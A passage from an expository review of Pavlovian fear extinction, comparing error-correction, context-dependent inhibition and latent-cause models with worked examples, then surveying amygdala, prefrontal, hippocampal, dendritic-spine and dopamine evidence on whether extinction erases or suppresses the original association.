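Gaps between trials cause a problem during extinction, however, if predictions can be negative. During a gap, a rat in chamber B would predict −0.25, get no shock and raise B's strength towards 0. The next tone would then produce an error again, which would weaken the tone further, and after enough trials the tone would have no strength left. Real inhibitors do not fade like this. Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla repeatedly presented an inhibitory cue on its own, and it still reduced the response to another cue as much as an inhibitor they had not presented alone. Paskewitz and colleagues therefore set the lowest possible prediction at zero, on the grounds that a shock can't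 be negative. With this floor, time in chamber B between trials causes no error, so B stays inhibitory and the tone keeps part of its strength.

The same arithmetic explains why it matters where a reminder shock is given. With k at 0.3, one unexpected shock in B raises B from −0.25 to 0.05, and the prediction for the tone in B becomes 0.3. A shock in another chamber leaves B unchanged.

But this explanation requires B to be a safety signal in its own right, which should reduce fear of any cue presented there. When Charles and colleagues tested rats with a newly feared click, the rats froze about as much in the extinction chamber as elsewhere. Paskewitz and colleagues cite an experiment that did find the extinction context to be inhibitory, so the evidence is mixed. It is harder to explain Bouton's finding that shocks in a room raise fear of an extinguished cue but not of a weakly trained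 cue that was equally frightening beforehand. If two cues produce the same prediction in the same room, the rule must give them the same strength, and a more frightening room should add equally to both.

### Inhibition that depends on context

Bouton's model leaves the original association whole and opposes it with an inhibitory one that depends on context. His account is verbal, but a simple formula captures its main idea:

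prediction = E − g × I

E is the strength of the original association, and I is the strength of the inhibitory one. g runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the present context matches the one in which extinction took place. With E and I both at 1, the prediction is 0 in the extinction chamber and 0.6 in a chamber that the rat treats as a 40% match. The formula yields all three kinds of renewal, and a partial match makes renewed fear weaker than the original. If elapsed time also alters the context, g falls during a delay and the response recovers by itself.

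In this model, chamber B affects only cues that have been extinguished there, as Charles and colleagues found. Paskewitz and colleagues describe an experiment that also supports this. The experimenters extinguished one cue in one chamber and a second cue in another, then tested half of the animals with the chambers swapped. If each chamber had simply become a safety signal, either one should have reduced fear of either cue, but the animals in the swapped group were more afraid than the others.

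Rescorla showed in pigeons that one stimulus can control which of two associations another stimulus brings out. He used two background stimuli, X and Y, which were a noise and a house light. Grain followed key light A except when X was on, and followed key light B only when Y was on. He then paired a third key light with grain and partly extinguished the birds' pecking at it. Adding X reduced pecking at this light and adding Y increased it, although neither had appeared with it before. When X and Y were on together, their effects roughly cancelled out.

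*Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction* reviews four possible causes of extinction. The animal may detect that the outcome now comes less often. The extinction trials may seem so unlike training that the response carries over poorly. Responding without the outcome may teach the animal to withhold the response, or the missing outcome may violate an expectation. The review finds the data most consistent with models that emphasise the unfamiliar trials and the violated expectation, provided they allow for inhibition that depends on context. It also notes an exception to the idea that only what an animal learns second depends on context. Presenting a cue alone before conditioning can slow that conditioning, and this effect depends on context even though it comes from the first phase.

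The weakness of Bouton's model is that it doesn't specify the value of g, so any amount of recovery can be attributed to a corresponding amount of change in the context. Paskewitz and colleagues object that the theory is difficult to evaluate without a mathematical formulation.

Error correction can imitate the model if the animal also represents combinations, such as "tone in chamber B", as features with their own strengths. Suppose the tone enters extinction at 0.5, and that the tone, chamber B and their combination are equally salient. The three share the correction, so each falls by about 0.17 and the tone keeps 0.33, instead of 0.25 without the combination. The more features an extinction trial activates, the less of the correction falls on the tone. This version reproduces the result with the swapped chambers. It also predicts that moving an animal to another chamber straight after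 conditioning will weaken the response at once, because "tone in chamber A" is no longer active, but rats usually show no such loss.

### Inhibition that fades with time

Paskewitz and colleagues explain spontaneous recovery by assuming that negative strengths shrink towards zero over time while positive ones don't change. In their simulations, a negative strength lost 0.2% of its size on each time step. The rat that had extinction in its training chamber ended with the tone at 0.4 and the chamber at −0.4. After 1,000 steps without either, the chamber's strength would be about −0.05, so the rat's prediction when the tone sounds in the chamber would be about 0.35.

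Other evidence supports the assumption that inhibition fades and excitation does not. Hendersen taught animals to fear one cue and to treat another as an inhibitor, then tested them after 1 or 35 days. They feared the first cue equally after either delay, but the inhibitory cue reduced their fear less after 35 days than after 1.

Some of the recovery data are also hard to explain with this model. When experimenters extinguish two cues at different times in the same chamber and test both in one session, responding is stronger to the cue extinguished earlier. Fading of the chamber's inhibition would increase responding to both cues equally, so Paskewitz and colleagues suggest that extinction also gives each cue some inhibition of its own.

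They derive a prediction that they believed was untested when they published in 2022. If the response recovers because the extinction chamber's inhibition fades, a delay should increase the response less in a different chamber, where that inhibition was never at work. In the strictest version of the model, the delay should add nothing there. Rosas and Bouton found that rats responded more after both a delay and a change of chamber than after either alone, which suggests that the strictest version is wrong. The delay could still add less in a new chamber than in the old one.

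### Inferring a hidden cause

In hidden-cause models, the animal sorts its experiences before it learns from them. In the model Redish and colleagues proposed in 2007, a run of missing rewards leads the animal to classify its situation as a new state with its own values. Gershman, Blei and Niv published a version based on statistical inference in 2010, and Gershman and colleagues extended it in 2017. They call the hidden variable a latent cause, meaning the unseen condition the animal takes to be responsible for the events on a trial. For a rat, a switched-on shock generator might be one latent cause and a switched-off generator another.

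In the 2017 model, each latent cause has its own strength for the tone. When a trial begins, the animal weights each known cause by timing alone, adding up 1 divided by the time since each earlier trial it assigned to that cause. A cause that was active often and recently therefore starts with a large weight. A new cause gets a fixed weight, α. The animal then multiplies each weight by the probability that the cause would produce what has just happened, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Finally, it applies the error-correction rule to each cause separately, multiplying each change by the probability that the cause was active.

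If ten pairings of tone and shock, one time unit apart, are followed one unit later by a tone without shock, the old cause has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.93. With α at 0.1, the old cause begins 29 times as likely as a new one. But the old cause has a strength of 1 and so predicts a shock, while a new cause has a strength of 0 and predicts none. If shocks vary around their expected size with a variance of 0.1, the absence of shock is only exp(−1² / (2 × 0.1)), or 0.0067, times as probable under the old cause as under a new one. Multiplying 2.93 by 0.0067 gives about 0.02 for the old cause, against 0.1 for a new one, so the probability that the old cause is still active is 16%.

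With a learning rate of 0.3, the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner rule would lower the tone's strength by 0.3. Here the strength falls by only 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.05. If the animal assigns this trial to the new cause, it is even more likely to assign the next trial without shock to that cause, because the new cause was active one time unit ago. The probability of the old cause drops to about 2%, and further trials barely affect the old association.

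An abrupt change protects the old memory because the error that would correct it is also evidence that the memory doesn't apply. If the animal had expected the shock less, its absence would have changed the old association more, as the following values show for the same ten trials and settings.

| Shock expected under the old cause | Probability that the old cause is active | Fall in the old association |
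|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 0.05 |

Gershman and colleagues call the middle of this range a "sweet spot", where the error is large enough to change the association but too small to suggest a new cause. Its location depends on the animal. An animal that treats outcomes as very variable will attribute a missing shock to chance, and one with a small α will seldom infer a new cause, so in both cases extinction comes closer to simple unlearning. Gershman and colleagues also expect many animals to weaken the old association a little at first and infer a new cause only as errors accumulate.

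Recovery over time follows from how the weights shrink. Suppose ten trials without shock come straight after the ten pairings. One unit later, timing alone makes the extinction cause about 4.4 times as likely as the conditioning cause. After 100 units, the two sets of trials are almost equally far in the past, so the ratio falls to about 1.1. The tone makes the rat expect a shock again because the conditioning cause is once more a serious possibility, although its stored strength has not changed.

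The ratio never drops below 1, so the model predicts that spontaneous recovery is never complete. Gershman and colleagues accept that a few reports of apparently complete recovery are inconsistent with their theory, and Quirk's finding that rats recovered fully by day 10 is a result of this kind. Researchers have also fitted α to each subject's behaviour to estimate how readily it infers new causes. These estimates predicted spontaneous recovery, which gives the model some support. Paskewitz and colleagues point out that latent-cause models have trouble with blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if a cue it already knows predicts the outcome. The basic Rescorla-Wagner rule explains blocking easily, because the known cue leaves almost no error to learn from.

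### Testing the cue-outcome association directly

Researchers can also test more directly whether extinction leaves the original association intact. Rescorla describes one such test, which combines an extinguished cue with another cue. Rats learned that cue B meant food, while cue C never did. Over 28 days, with eight trials a day, he presented both without food. From about the tenth day, the rats responded no more to B than to C, and their response to B had also stopped recovering from one day to the next. He then added each cue to a third that drew a moderate response. Adding B increased the response greatly, but adding C did not. Some effect of the training with B had therefore survived 224 trials without food, well after it had disappeared from the rats' responses to B alone.

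In a 1996 experiment, Rescorla tested whether all of the original learning survives extinction. He trained rats with two lights and two sounds. One light and one sound signalled pellets, and the other two cues signalled liquid sucrose. He extinguished two of the cues and then paired one of the foods with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats then responded less to the cues that had signalled that food. The illness had followed the food and never the cues, so the rats must have remembered which food each cue signalled. The drop was as large for the extinguished cues as for the others, and Rescorla concluded that this information had survived extinction intact.

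*Effects of several extinction treatments upon the integrity of Pavlovian stimulus-outcome associations* (Delamater, 1996) measured the association by its effect on a different behaviour. Delamater taught 32 rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. Separately, the rats learned that a noise signalled one of the foods and a light the other. He then presented one of these cues 80 times without food over ten days. In the final test, the rats could use both the lever and the chain, but neither produced food. A cue normally makes rats work harder at the response that has earned the same food. The extinguished cue did this about as well as the other one, although the rats visited the food cup less often during it (6.2 visits a minute against 8.2).

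Delamater found similar results when he paired the cues with a different food, or presented cues and food at random or separately. He suggested that extinction leaves the link between cue and outcome in place and builds an inhibitory link between the cue and the response. On this view, the rat still expects food but no longer goes to the cup.

These tests are limited evidence that nothing is lost. They show that the rat still knows which food the cue signalled, but a weakened association might carry that information just as well. Extinction could also weaken the association, which might then recover spontaneously before the test, since making a food unattractive takes several days. Rescorla (1996) raised this possibility in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments* for a parallel case, the link between a response and the food it earns.

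Later experiments suggest that the association does not always survive extinction. In *Pavlovian Extinction and Recovery Effects in Aversive Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer*, Campese, Kim and colleagues (2017) measured how a fear cue affects rats' performance of a response that avoids shock. The cue's influence could return with time or after new shocks when extinction came before the avoidance training, but the cue had less influence when extinction came just before the test. This may reflect a loss of general motivation, since shock was the only outcome and the test could not show whether the rats remembered a particular outcome.

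*Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT), instrumental outcome devaluation* reports a test in 56 people that did involve different outcomes. Participants saw an extinguished cue together with a non-extinguished one, each linked to the outcome of a different response. They made an average of 16.3 responses for the outcome of the non-extinguished cue and 10.3 for the outcome of the extinguished cue, compared with 13.8 before the cues appeared. Because the two cues competed, part of the drop from 13.8 to 10.3 could come from participants choosing the other response more often. Even so, the result differs clearly from Delamater's, in which extinction had no detectable effect on the choice.

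### Partial erasure with new inhibition

Delamater and Westbrook (2013), in *Psychological and Neural Mechanisms of Experimental Extinction*, argue that partial erasure combined with new inhibitory learning can account for spontaneous recovery, renewal, reinstatement and rapid reacquisition. The rat whose tone fell from 0.5 to 0.25 while chamber B fell to −0.25 is an example. The tone's remaining 0.25 is enough for the response to return when the inhibition is absent, but because the tone lost 0.25, the renewed response would be weaker than in a rat that had not undergone extinction.

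How much of the association disappears depends on which error drives learning. The Rescorla-Wagner rule uses a common error, the gap between the outcome and the sum of all the predictions. In the example, this error is zero once the predictions from the tone and the chamber cancel out. But if the tone's own error also drives learning, the gap between no shock and its prediction of 0.25 will keep weakening the association until it is gone. Delamater and Westbrook consider both kinds of error in their review. Two cues that an animal always meets together share the common error, so under the Rescorla-Wagner rule they should change by the same amount. In some of Rescorla's experiments they did not, which he called a potentially serious flaw in the theory.

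Whether extinction erases or inhibits fear also seems to depend on its timing and amount. *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?* (2006), a commentary on the early-extinction experiments of Myers and colleagues, concludes that it can be either, depending on how soon extinction follows training. In *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms* (2017), An, Kim and colleagues looked for signs of each in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala of rats. Inhibition was prevalent after one extinction session, but with repeated sessions it faded and erasure became prevalent.

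The basic error-correction rule does not predict this, because learning should stop once the prediction is zero. But if inhibition fades between sessions, each new session begins with some error. Suppose the tone is at 0.4 and the chamber's inhibition has faded completely. The next session lowers both by 0.2, leaving the tone at 0.2. After another long gap, the following session lowers the tone to 0.1. Each spaced session would halve the tone's remaining value, even if the rat stopped responding within every session.

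### Why a zero response does not separate the models

When a rat stops freezing to the tone in chamber B, the models disagree about what it has stored.

| Model | Original association after extinction | What keeps the response at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction, tone only | Gone | Nothing, since no prediction of shock remains |
| Error correction, tone and chamber | Half remains in the worked example | The negative strength of chamber B |
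| Context-dependent inhibition | Unchanged | An inhibitory association that operates in B |
| Hidden causes | Slightly weaker | The inference that the old cause is no longer active |

Part of the difficulty is that, if the tone and the chamber (B) are the only features, a prediction of zero gives one equation, tone + B = 0, for two unknown strengths. Strengths of 0 and 0 satisfy it, as do 0.25 and −0.25 or 0.5 and −0.5. The prediction also may not be zero when the rat stops freezing, because a weak expectation of shock might not be enough to make it freeze. This could explain Pavlov's observation that extinction continues to deepen after the response disappears.

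Two further tests can separate the tone's strength from the chamber's. Presenting the tone in a new chamber measures the tone with little contribution from the chamber, and presenting a different feared cue, such as a click, in B measures B by itself. Charles and colleagues did both, and found that the tone was frightening in the new chamber and that B did not reduce fear of the click. If the tone has positive strength and B has none, something specific to their combination must hold the response down when the tone is presented in B. These results therefore favour Bouton's model, or an error-correction model that includes combinations, over one in which the chamber is a simple safety signal.

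We still cannot tell from these measurements how much of the old association is missing, because some of the inhibition may carry over to the new chamber and weaken the renewed response. Testing after both a long delay and a change of chamber should remove more of the inhibition, and a complete return of the response would then be good evidence against erasure. The test also needs a sensitive measure, because a rat that freezes nearly all the time could lose a moderate part of the association without freezing noticeably less.

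Hidden-cause models and simple error correction differ in how the size of the error affects learning. Under the basic Rescorla-Wagner rule, a larger gap between expectation and outcome always weakens the association more. Under the hidden-cause model, the effect on the old association grows with the gap up to a point and then shrinks. Withdrawing the shock gradually should therefore erase more than stopping it abruptly, which is the reasoning behind experiments on gradual extinction. But a benefit from gradual withdrawal would not be enough to confirm hidden causes, because Paskewitz and colleagues also found one in simulations without them. In their model, a cue that still sometimes predicts shock keeps the animal's attention, so more of the correction falls on the cue and less on the chamber. The hidden-cause model instead attributes the benefit to the animal treating the new trials as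 a continuation of the old situation.

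## Brain circuits and dopamine signals in extinction

When a rat stops freezing to a tone, its behavior does not show whether extinction erased the association or suppressed it, but brain recordings sometimes can. If neurons that learned to respond to the tone fall silent during extinction and fire again when fear returns, at least part of the original learning has survived. Researchers can also switch specific groups of neurons on or off and see whether fear comes back. Most of this work is on fear in rats and mice, while research on learned reward has focused on dopamine, a chemical messenger whose release changes when an expected reward does not arrive.

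### From the tone to freezing

Fear of a tone depends on the amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in each side of the brain. Signals about the tone and the shock meet in its lateral nucleus. *Neuronal signalling of fear memory*, a review of recordings combined with lesions and drugs, concludes that the lateral nucleus is a crucial site of fear memory. Researchers often call the lateral nucleus and the neighbouring basal nucleus together the basolateral amygdala. When a feared tone sounds, activity there drives the central nucleus, which signals the parts of the midbrain and hypothalamus that produce freezing and other fear reactions.

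Extinction inhibits that output. The infralimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, sends strong connections to the intercalated cells, inhibitory cells between the basolateral amygdala and the central nucleus. According to *Circadian Rhythms in Fear Conditioning*, when an animal recalls extinction, the infralimbic cortex activates the intercalated cells, which inhibit the central nucleus and so prevent the fear response. The tone could therefore still excite cells in the lateral nucleus without making the rat freeze. The neighbouring prelimbic cortex instead excites the basolateral amygdala and increases fear. The hippocampus, which is important for memory of places, supplies information about the context.

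This circuit resembles Bouton's account of extinction. The amygdala would hold the original association, the infralimbic cortex and the intercalated cells would inhibit it, and the hippocampus would control how strongly the inhibition applies in a given place. The match is only approximate because, according to the review of neuronal signalling, extinction also reduces the learned changes in the lateral nucleus, the part of the amygdala that stores the association.

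### A memory of extinction in the prefrontal cortex

Rats seem to need the infralimbic cortex to remember extinction but not to undergo it. Rats with lesions that destroy more than 70% of the region still learn to fear a tone, and they still stop freezing when the tone is repeatedly played without shocks. But a day later, they freeze as if they had never had extinction training.

Milad and Quirk (2002), in *Neurons in medial prefrontal cortex signal memory for fear extinction*, looked for the corresponding activity in rats without lesions by recording single neurons through fine implanted wires. The rats heard five tones alone, five tones that each ended with a shock and, an hour later, 20 tones without shock. Freezing rose to 75% during conditioning and fell to 10% by the end of extinction. When the rats heard 15 more tones the next day, they froze 35% of the time, compared with 80% for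 rats that had gone through conditioning but not extinction.

Milad and Quirk recorded 31 neurons in the infralimbic cortex of rats. The neurons did not respond to the tone during conditioning or extinction, although freezing fell fast during extinction. They began to respond on the second day, within 400 milliseconds of the tone's start, and mainly in the rats that froze least. Across 12 rats, the increase in firing correlated with the return of freezing at −0.73. Neurons in the prelimbic cortex and another neighbouring region showed no such change. Some other mechanism must therefore reduce freezing during the extinction session, while the infralimbic cortex appears to support a memory that forms afterwards.

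Milad and Quirk then tested whether the infralimbic activity causes the drop in fear or merely accompanies it. They conditioned new rats, gave them no extinction, and the next day sent a weak current into the infralimbic cortex 100 to 400 milliseconds after each tone began, to imitate the natural response. On the first tone, these rats froze 60% of the time. Rats without stimulation froze 82% of the time, and rats that received the same current between tones froze 90%. Over the whole test, the three groups averaged 28%, 70% and 73%, respectively. Stimulating the prelimbic cortex had no effect. The current did not seem to be rewarding, since rats that had pressed a bar 20 times a minute for food pressed it 0.3 times a minute after a week in which it delivered only the current.

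The stimulated rats had not undergone extinction, so on the first tone their association with shock should have been as strong as in the other rats. This is good evidence that infralimbic activity can reduce fear while the association is intact, but it doesn't show that ordinary extinction leaves the association equally intact. The stimulated rats also froze little on the third day, when they received no current. Milad and Quirk suggest that the stimulation may have strengthened extinction directly, or that freezing less on the early tones may have sped up later extinction.

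Later recordings conflict with those of Milad and Quirk. Chang, Berke and Maren (2010), in *Single-Unit Activity in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Immediate and Delayed Extinction*, found that infralimbic neurons responded to the tone early in extinction and that the responses shrank as it continued, whether extinction began ten minutes or a day after conditioning. On the later test, the neurons fired more in animals that had failed to extinguish, the reverse of the correlation Milad and Quirk reported. Giustino and Maren (2015), in *The Role of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex in the Conditioning and Extinction*, critically reviewed the proposal that the prelimbic cortex promotes fear and the infralimbic cortex suppresses it.

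It is also uncertain which route the infralimbic cortex acts through. Milad and Quirk proposed the intercalated cells, whereas *Fear extinction requires infralimbic cortex projections to the basolateral amygdala* (Bloodgood, Sugam and colleagues, 2018) points to its connections with the basolateral amygdala. The first route would block the output of the fear memory by inhibiting the central nucleus, while the second could alter the activity of the cells that hold the memory. The infralimbic cortex may also have a role outside fear. *Pharmacological stimulation of infralimbic cortex after fear conditioning facilitates subsequent fear extinction* cites evidence that stimulating this region helps animals extinguish responses learned for a reward.

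### Fear neurons and extinction neurons

Herry, Ciocchi and colleagues (2008), in *Switching on and off fear by distinct neuronal circuits*, followed single neurons in the mouse amygdala through conditioning, extinction and renewal. The mice heard two tones of different pitch, only one of which came with a shock. A day later, they froze to that tone in a different chamber. Herry and colleagues then extinguished the fear by playing the tone 24 times without shock, after which the mice froze to it no more than to the safe tone.

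The researchers recorded 259 neurons in the basal nucleus. After conditioning, 43 of them, which the researchers called fear neurons, began to respond to the tone that had been paired with shock. Extinction abolished this response, and the tone then reduced their firing. Another 35, which they called extinction neurons, did not respond to the tone after conditioning but began to do so during extinction. The two groups were mixed together in the nucleus.

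To test whether extinction neurons simply responded to anything the mouse no longer feared, Herry and colleagues conditioned some mice to fear two tones, then extinguished their fear of only one. Extinction neurons responded to the extinguished tone, and fear neurons responded to the other. The sample included only nine extinction neurons and eight fear neurons from three mice.

In the main test, a week after extinction, the tone still activated the extinction neurons and left the fear neurons quiet when the mice heard it in the extinction chamber. Herry and colleagues then moved the mice to the chamber where they had received the shocks and played the tone again. The mice froze as they had after conditioning, the fear neurons fired and the extinction neurons stopped responding. Stimulating other brain regions while recording from the same neurons also showed that the two groups have different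 connections.

| | Fear neurons | Extinction neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the tone after conditioning | Increased | None, or slightly reduced |
| Response after extinction | Reduced firing | Increased |
| Response on return to the conditioning chamber | Increased | None |
| Received input from the hippocampus | 5 of 14 tested | 0 of 9 |
| Received input from the medial prefrontal cortex | 0 of 8 | 7 of 9 |
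| Sent output to the medial prefrontal cortex | 5 of 8 | 3 of 6 |

The fear neurons responded to the tone again without any new shock, so the change that first made them respond must have survived, either in those neurons or in the cells that excite them. The drop in their firing after extinction also looks more like active inhibition than loss of the learned response, since that loss would only have made them stop responding to the tone, as before conditioning. The extinction neurons became more active one trial before the fear neurons' firing began to decline, and both changes came before the mice froze less. The extinction neurons might therefore inhibit the fear neurons, but a shared input that reached the extinction neurons first would produce the same order.

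Herry and colleagues also temporarily inactivated the basal nucleus. The mice could no longer switch between high and low fear, but their memories and their ability to express fear were unaffected. The basal nucleus therefore seems to determine which memory controls behaviour, and the memories are probably stored at least partly elsewhere.

### The hippocampus and the return of fear

Fear neurons receive input from the hippocampus, so signals about a change of place could reach them directly. *Memory Trace for Fear Extinction*, a review, describes a related mechanism in the lateral nucleus. Input from the auditory cortex carries the tone, and input from the ventral hippocampus carries the context. When both arrive together, they reactivate cells that were active when the animal first learned the fear. The review treats renewal as learning in its own right because it depends on the connection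 between these two inputs and not only on the loss of inhibition.

Researchers have tested the role of the hippocampus by damaging or briefly inactivating it. *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models* lists seven studies in which this disrupted renewal, and one, by Frohardt and colleagues, in which it disrupted reinstatement. Inactivating the hippocampus also abolished the neural signs of renewal in the amygdala.

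A lesion that abolished renewal but spared reinstatement, or the reverse, would be good evidence that the two effects rely on partly separate mechanisms. The studies in that list do not allow this comparison, because the evidence on renewal and the evidence on reinstatement come from different experiments. They also do not show that any damage to the hippocampus abolishes both effects. A permanent lesion and a temporary drug can affect behaviour differently, and only reinstatement requires the rat to learn that a chamber has become dangerous.

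Lacagnina, Brockway and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct hippocampal engrams control extinction and relapse of fear memory*, studied the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus. An engram is a group of cells whose activity stores a memory. The researchers genetically labeled the cells that were active during a chosen session so that they could identify the same cells later and control them with light. The mice learned to fear a chamber rather than a tone, and extinction consisted of time in the chamber without shock.

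Lacagnina and colleagues found that extinction in mice made the cells active during the original fear learning less likely to become active again, and activated a second group, the extinction cells. Silencing the extinction cells with light increased the animals' fear again. Stimulating the fear cells also increased fear, while stimulating the extinction cells reduced it and prevented spontaneous recovery. The balance between the two groups therefore affects whether an extinguished fear returns.

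Silencing the extinction cells is a more informative test of whether the old memory survives than stimulating the fear cells, because the chamber itself then brought out the fear. Stimulating the fear cells directly bypasses the connections that normally activate them, so it could produce freezing even if extinction had weakened the link between the chamber and those cells.

It is also unclear how the fear cells become less active. Lacagnina and colleagues suggested that the extinction cells suppress them. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* suggests instead that the prefrontal cortex inhibits the fear cells during extinction, and that the extinction cells arise afterwards as the animal comes to see the place as a new, safe environment.

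More recent experiments support the idea of separate groups of cells for fear and extinction. In *Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear*, the researchers triggered relapse in rats through the nucleus reuniens, a region of the thalamus. Relapse required the fear memory in the dorsal hippocampus, and reactivating the hippocampal fear cells was enough to cause it. Reactivating cells labelled while the rats recalled extinction inhibited relapse instead. These rats feared a tone, whereas Lacagnina's mice feared a place, so the result does not seem to depend on one kind of fear.

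### Physical evidence that extinction reverses some changes

The experiments on cell groups show that some of the original learning survives extinction, but other measurements suggest that extinction also reverses some of the changes made by conditioning. Neurons receive much of their input at dendritic spines, small protrusions on their branches. Spines can grow and disappear over days, and researchers can use two-photon microscopy to image the same spines repeatedly in a living mouse.

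Lai, Franke and Gan (2012), in *Opposite effects of fear conditioning and extinction on dendritic spine remodelling*, measured changes in dendritic spines in the mouse frontal association cortex, which combines information from several senses. Spines disappeared faster when mice learned to fear a tone. Extinction made new spines form faster, close to where conditioning had removed others. The amount of spine change correlated with how much the mice froze.

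In the auditory cortex, by contrast, conditioning adds dendritic spines and extinction removes some of the new ones. In *Fear extinction reverses dendritic spine formation induced by fear conditioning*, Lai, Adler and Gan (2018) gave mice three pairings of a tone and a shock. Two days later, 16.4% of spines were new, compared with about 9% in mice that had received only tones, only shocks, or both at separate times. Conditioned mice that then went through extinction lost new spines at about twice the rate of those that did not (11.3% against 5.3%). Extinction had no reliable effect on spines that existed before conditioning.

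The spine loss was specific to the extinguished tone. Some mice learned to fear two tones and then had extinction with only one of them. Of the spines that grew when the mice learned to fear the first tone, 31% survived extinction of that tone and 62% survived extinction of the other. The figures for the second tone were 35% and 65%. Extinguishing a tone therefore removed about half of the new spines for that tone that would otherwise have lasted.

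These results are hard to reconcile with the view that extinction only adds inhibition and leaves every connection from conditioning in place, but they do not show that extinction erased the memory. Mice with no pairings also grew new spines, so more than half of the new spines in the conditioned mice would probably have appeared anyway, and an image does not show which ones contribute to fear. The presence of a spine is also weak evidence of how strong its connection is. The groups were small, typically four or five mice. The cortex is also not the region most likely to store the association, although Lai and colleagues cite several studies that suggest partial reversal in the amygdala as well.

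Another result suggests that the brain keeps some trace even of the spines it loses. After extinction, Lai and colleagues conditioned some mice to the same tone again. New spines tended to grow within about two micrometres of where spines had grown the first time. This did not happen in mice that learned about a different tone or received tones and shocks unpaired. The nerve fibre that had contacted the earlier spine may still have been nearby and able to reconnect. If so, the brain could rebuild a lost connection faster than it first formed, which might contribute to rapid reacquisition.

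Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction*, measured the activity of spines as well as their shape, again in the frontal association cortex. Spines whose response to the tone had grown in the two days after conditioning responded less after extinction. After extinction, the tone also reduced activity in spines that had regrown almost exactly where conditioning had removed them, but not in other new spines. The regrown spines may therefore oppose the learned response, not just restore the old wiring. Li and colleagues caution that this analysis included few animals.

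The number of spines is a poor measure of how much an animal remembers, because conditioning removes spines in the frontal association cortex and adds them in the auditory cortex. Extinction can reverse these changes by growing spines in the first region and eliminating them in the second. In a simulated network, Li and colleagues restored the connections that conditioning had removed, and the network responded less to the feared tone. Restoring the same amount of connection strength at random locations did not have this effect.

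A more direct test would be to image the spines when fear returns without new shocks, for example after a delay or in another chamber. If fear returned in full while the spines that extinction had removed were still missing, the memory could not have depended on those spines. If the spines grew back as fear returned, it would be hard to tell whether the regrowth caused the fear or resulted from it.

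### Dopamine and the missing reward

During reward learning, midbrain dopamine neurons signal something close to the error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. *Timing and expectation of reward* summarises the pattern. The neurons fire a burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward. As a cue comes to predict the reward, the burst moves to the cue, and the neurons stop responding to the reward. If the reward then fails to arrive, the neurons pause shortly after it was due.

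If a reward is worth 1, the prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1 when the reward is unexpected, 1 − 1 = 0 when it is fully expected, and 0 − 1 = −1 when it is fully expected but does not come. In dopamine neurons, these values correspond to a burst, no response and a pause, respectively.

Recordings during extinction do not entirely fit this account. According to Song and Fellous (2014), the burst at the cue decays, as unlearning would predict, but the cue also begins to inhibit the neurons' firing. If extinction only returned the cue's value to zero, the neurons should just stop responding to it. The inhibitory response suggests that the animal learns something new, perhaps that the cue now signals no reward. Pan and colleagues (2008) recorded dopamine neurons while rewards were missing and used their findings to build a model that reproduces key features of reward extinction.

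A decaying dopamine burst with added inhibition could also lead to spontaneous recovery if the inhibition fades faster than the cue's remaining value, as Paskewitz and colleagues assume for fear. But if the neurons' response reflects only the sum of the remaining value and the inhibition, it does not show how much of the original value has been lost.

### Dopamine and the missing shock

When an animal expects a shock and none comes, the prediction error is positive. If a shock is worth −1, its absence produces an error of 0 − (−1) = 1, the same as an unexpected reward worth 1. In *Dopamine neurons drive fear extinction learning by signaling the omission of expected aversive outcomes*, Salinas-Hernández, Vogel and colleagues (2018) found that dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, fired in mice when an expected shock did not come. The neurons fired this way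 only at the beginning of extinction, when the absence of the shock was still surprising, and the size of the signal correlated strongly with extinction learning.

Work from Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT suggests where this signal acts. *Amygdala Reward Neurons Form and Store Fear Extinction Memory* (Kim, Tonegawa and Zhang, 2020) reported that fear extinction involves a genetically distinct group of neurons in the basolateral amygdala that also respond to rewards. MIT Biology's *Dopamine signals when a fear can be forgotten* places these neurons in the posterior part of the basolateral amygdala, while neurons in the anterior part encode the fear of the place where the mouse received a shock. The two populations compete. On this account, a mouse uses some of the same cells to learn that a place is safe and to learn that something is good.

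Zhang, Flick and colleagues (2025, *Dopamine induces fear extinction by activating the reward-responding amygdala neurons*) examined what prompts the posterior cells to form the extinction memory. They found that distinct groups of neurons in the ventral tegmental area send dopamine to the two populations. Disrupting the pathway to the reward-responsive cells impaired extinction (Neuroscience News, *Dopamine Signals Teach the Brain to Unlearn Fear*). Michele Pignatelli di Spinazzola, a co-author, told the Picower Institute that dopamine is "essential to initiate fear extinction".

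These experiments support suppression more than erasure, because the new memory forms in different cells from the old one. But they don't establish how much the fear cells change. Extinction could reduce fear by strengthening the new memory, weakening the old one, or doing both in the same session.

Dopamine does not always reduce fear, however. Patel, Tat and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine Response to Unexpected Aversive Outcomes Drives the Return of Extinguished Fear*, measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, another target of the midbrain's dopamine neurons, while extinguished fear returned. Five mice received six pairings of a tone with a shock, then two extinction sessions of 12 tones each. A week later, the mice heard six more tones without shock, and dopamine fell below its starting level over the session. The next day, each mouse received a single shock before hearing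 the tone again. The mice froze more, and dopamine stayed close to its starting level.

The shock also released a brief peak of dopamine. Fear returned more strongly when Patel and colleagues used light to increase dopamine release during the shock, and less strongly when they inhibited the dopamine fibres. These manipulations are better evidence than the recordings that dopamine contributes to reinstatement, because every recorded mouse received the shock on the second test day, so there was no recorded group without it for comparison.

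| Event | Outcome minus expectation | Dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected reward | +1 | Burst |
| Fully expected reward | 0 | No response |
| Expected reward does not come | −1 | Pause |
| Expected shock does not come | +1 | Burst in the ventral tegmental area |
| Unexpected shock | −1 | Peak in the nucleus accumbens core |

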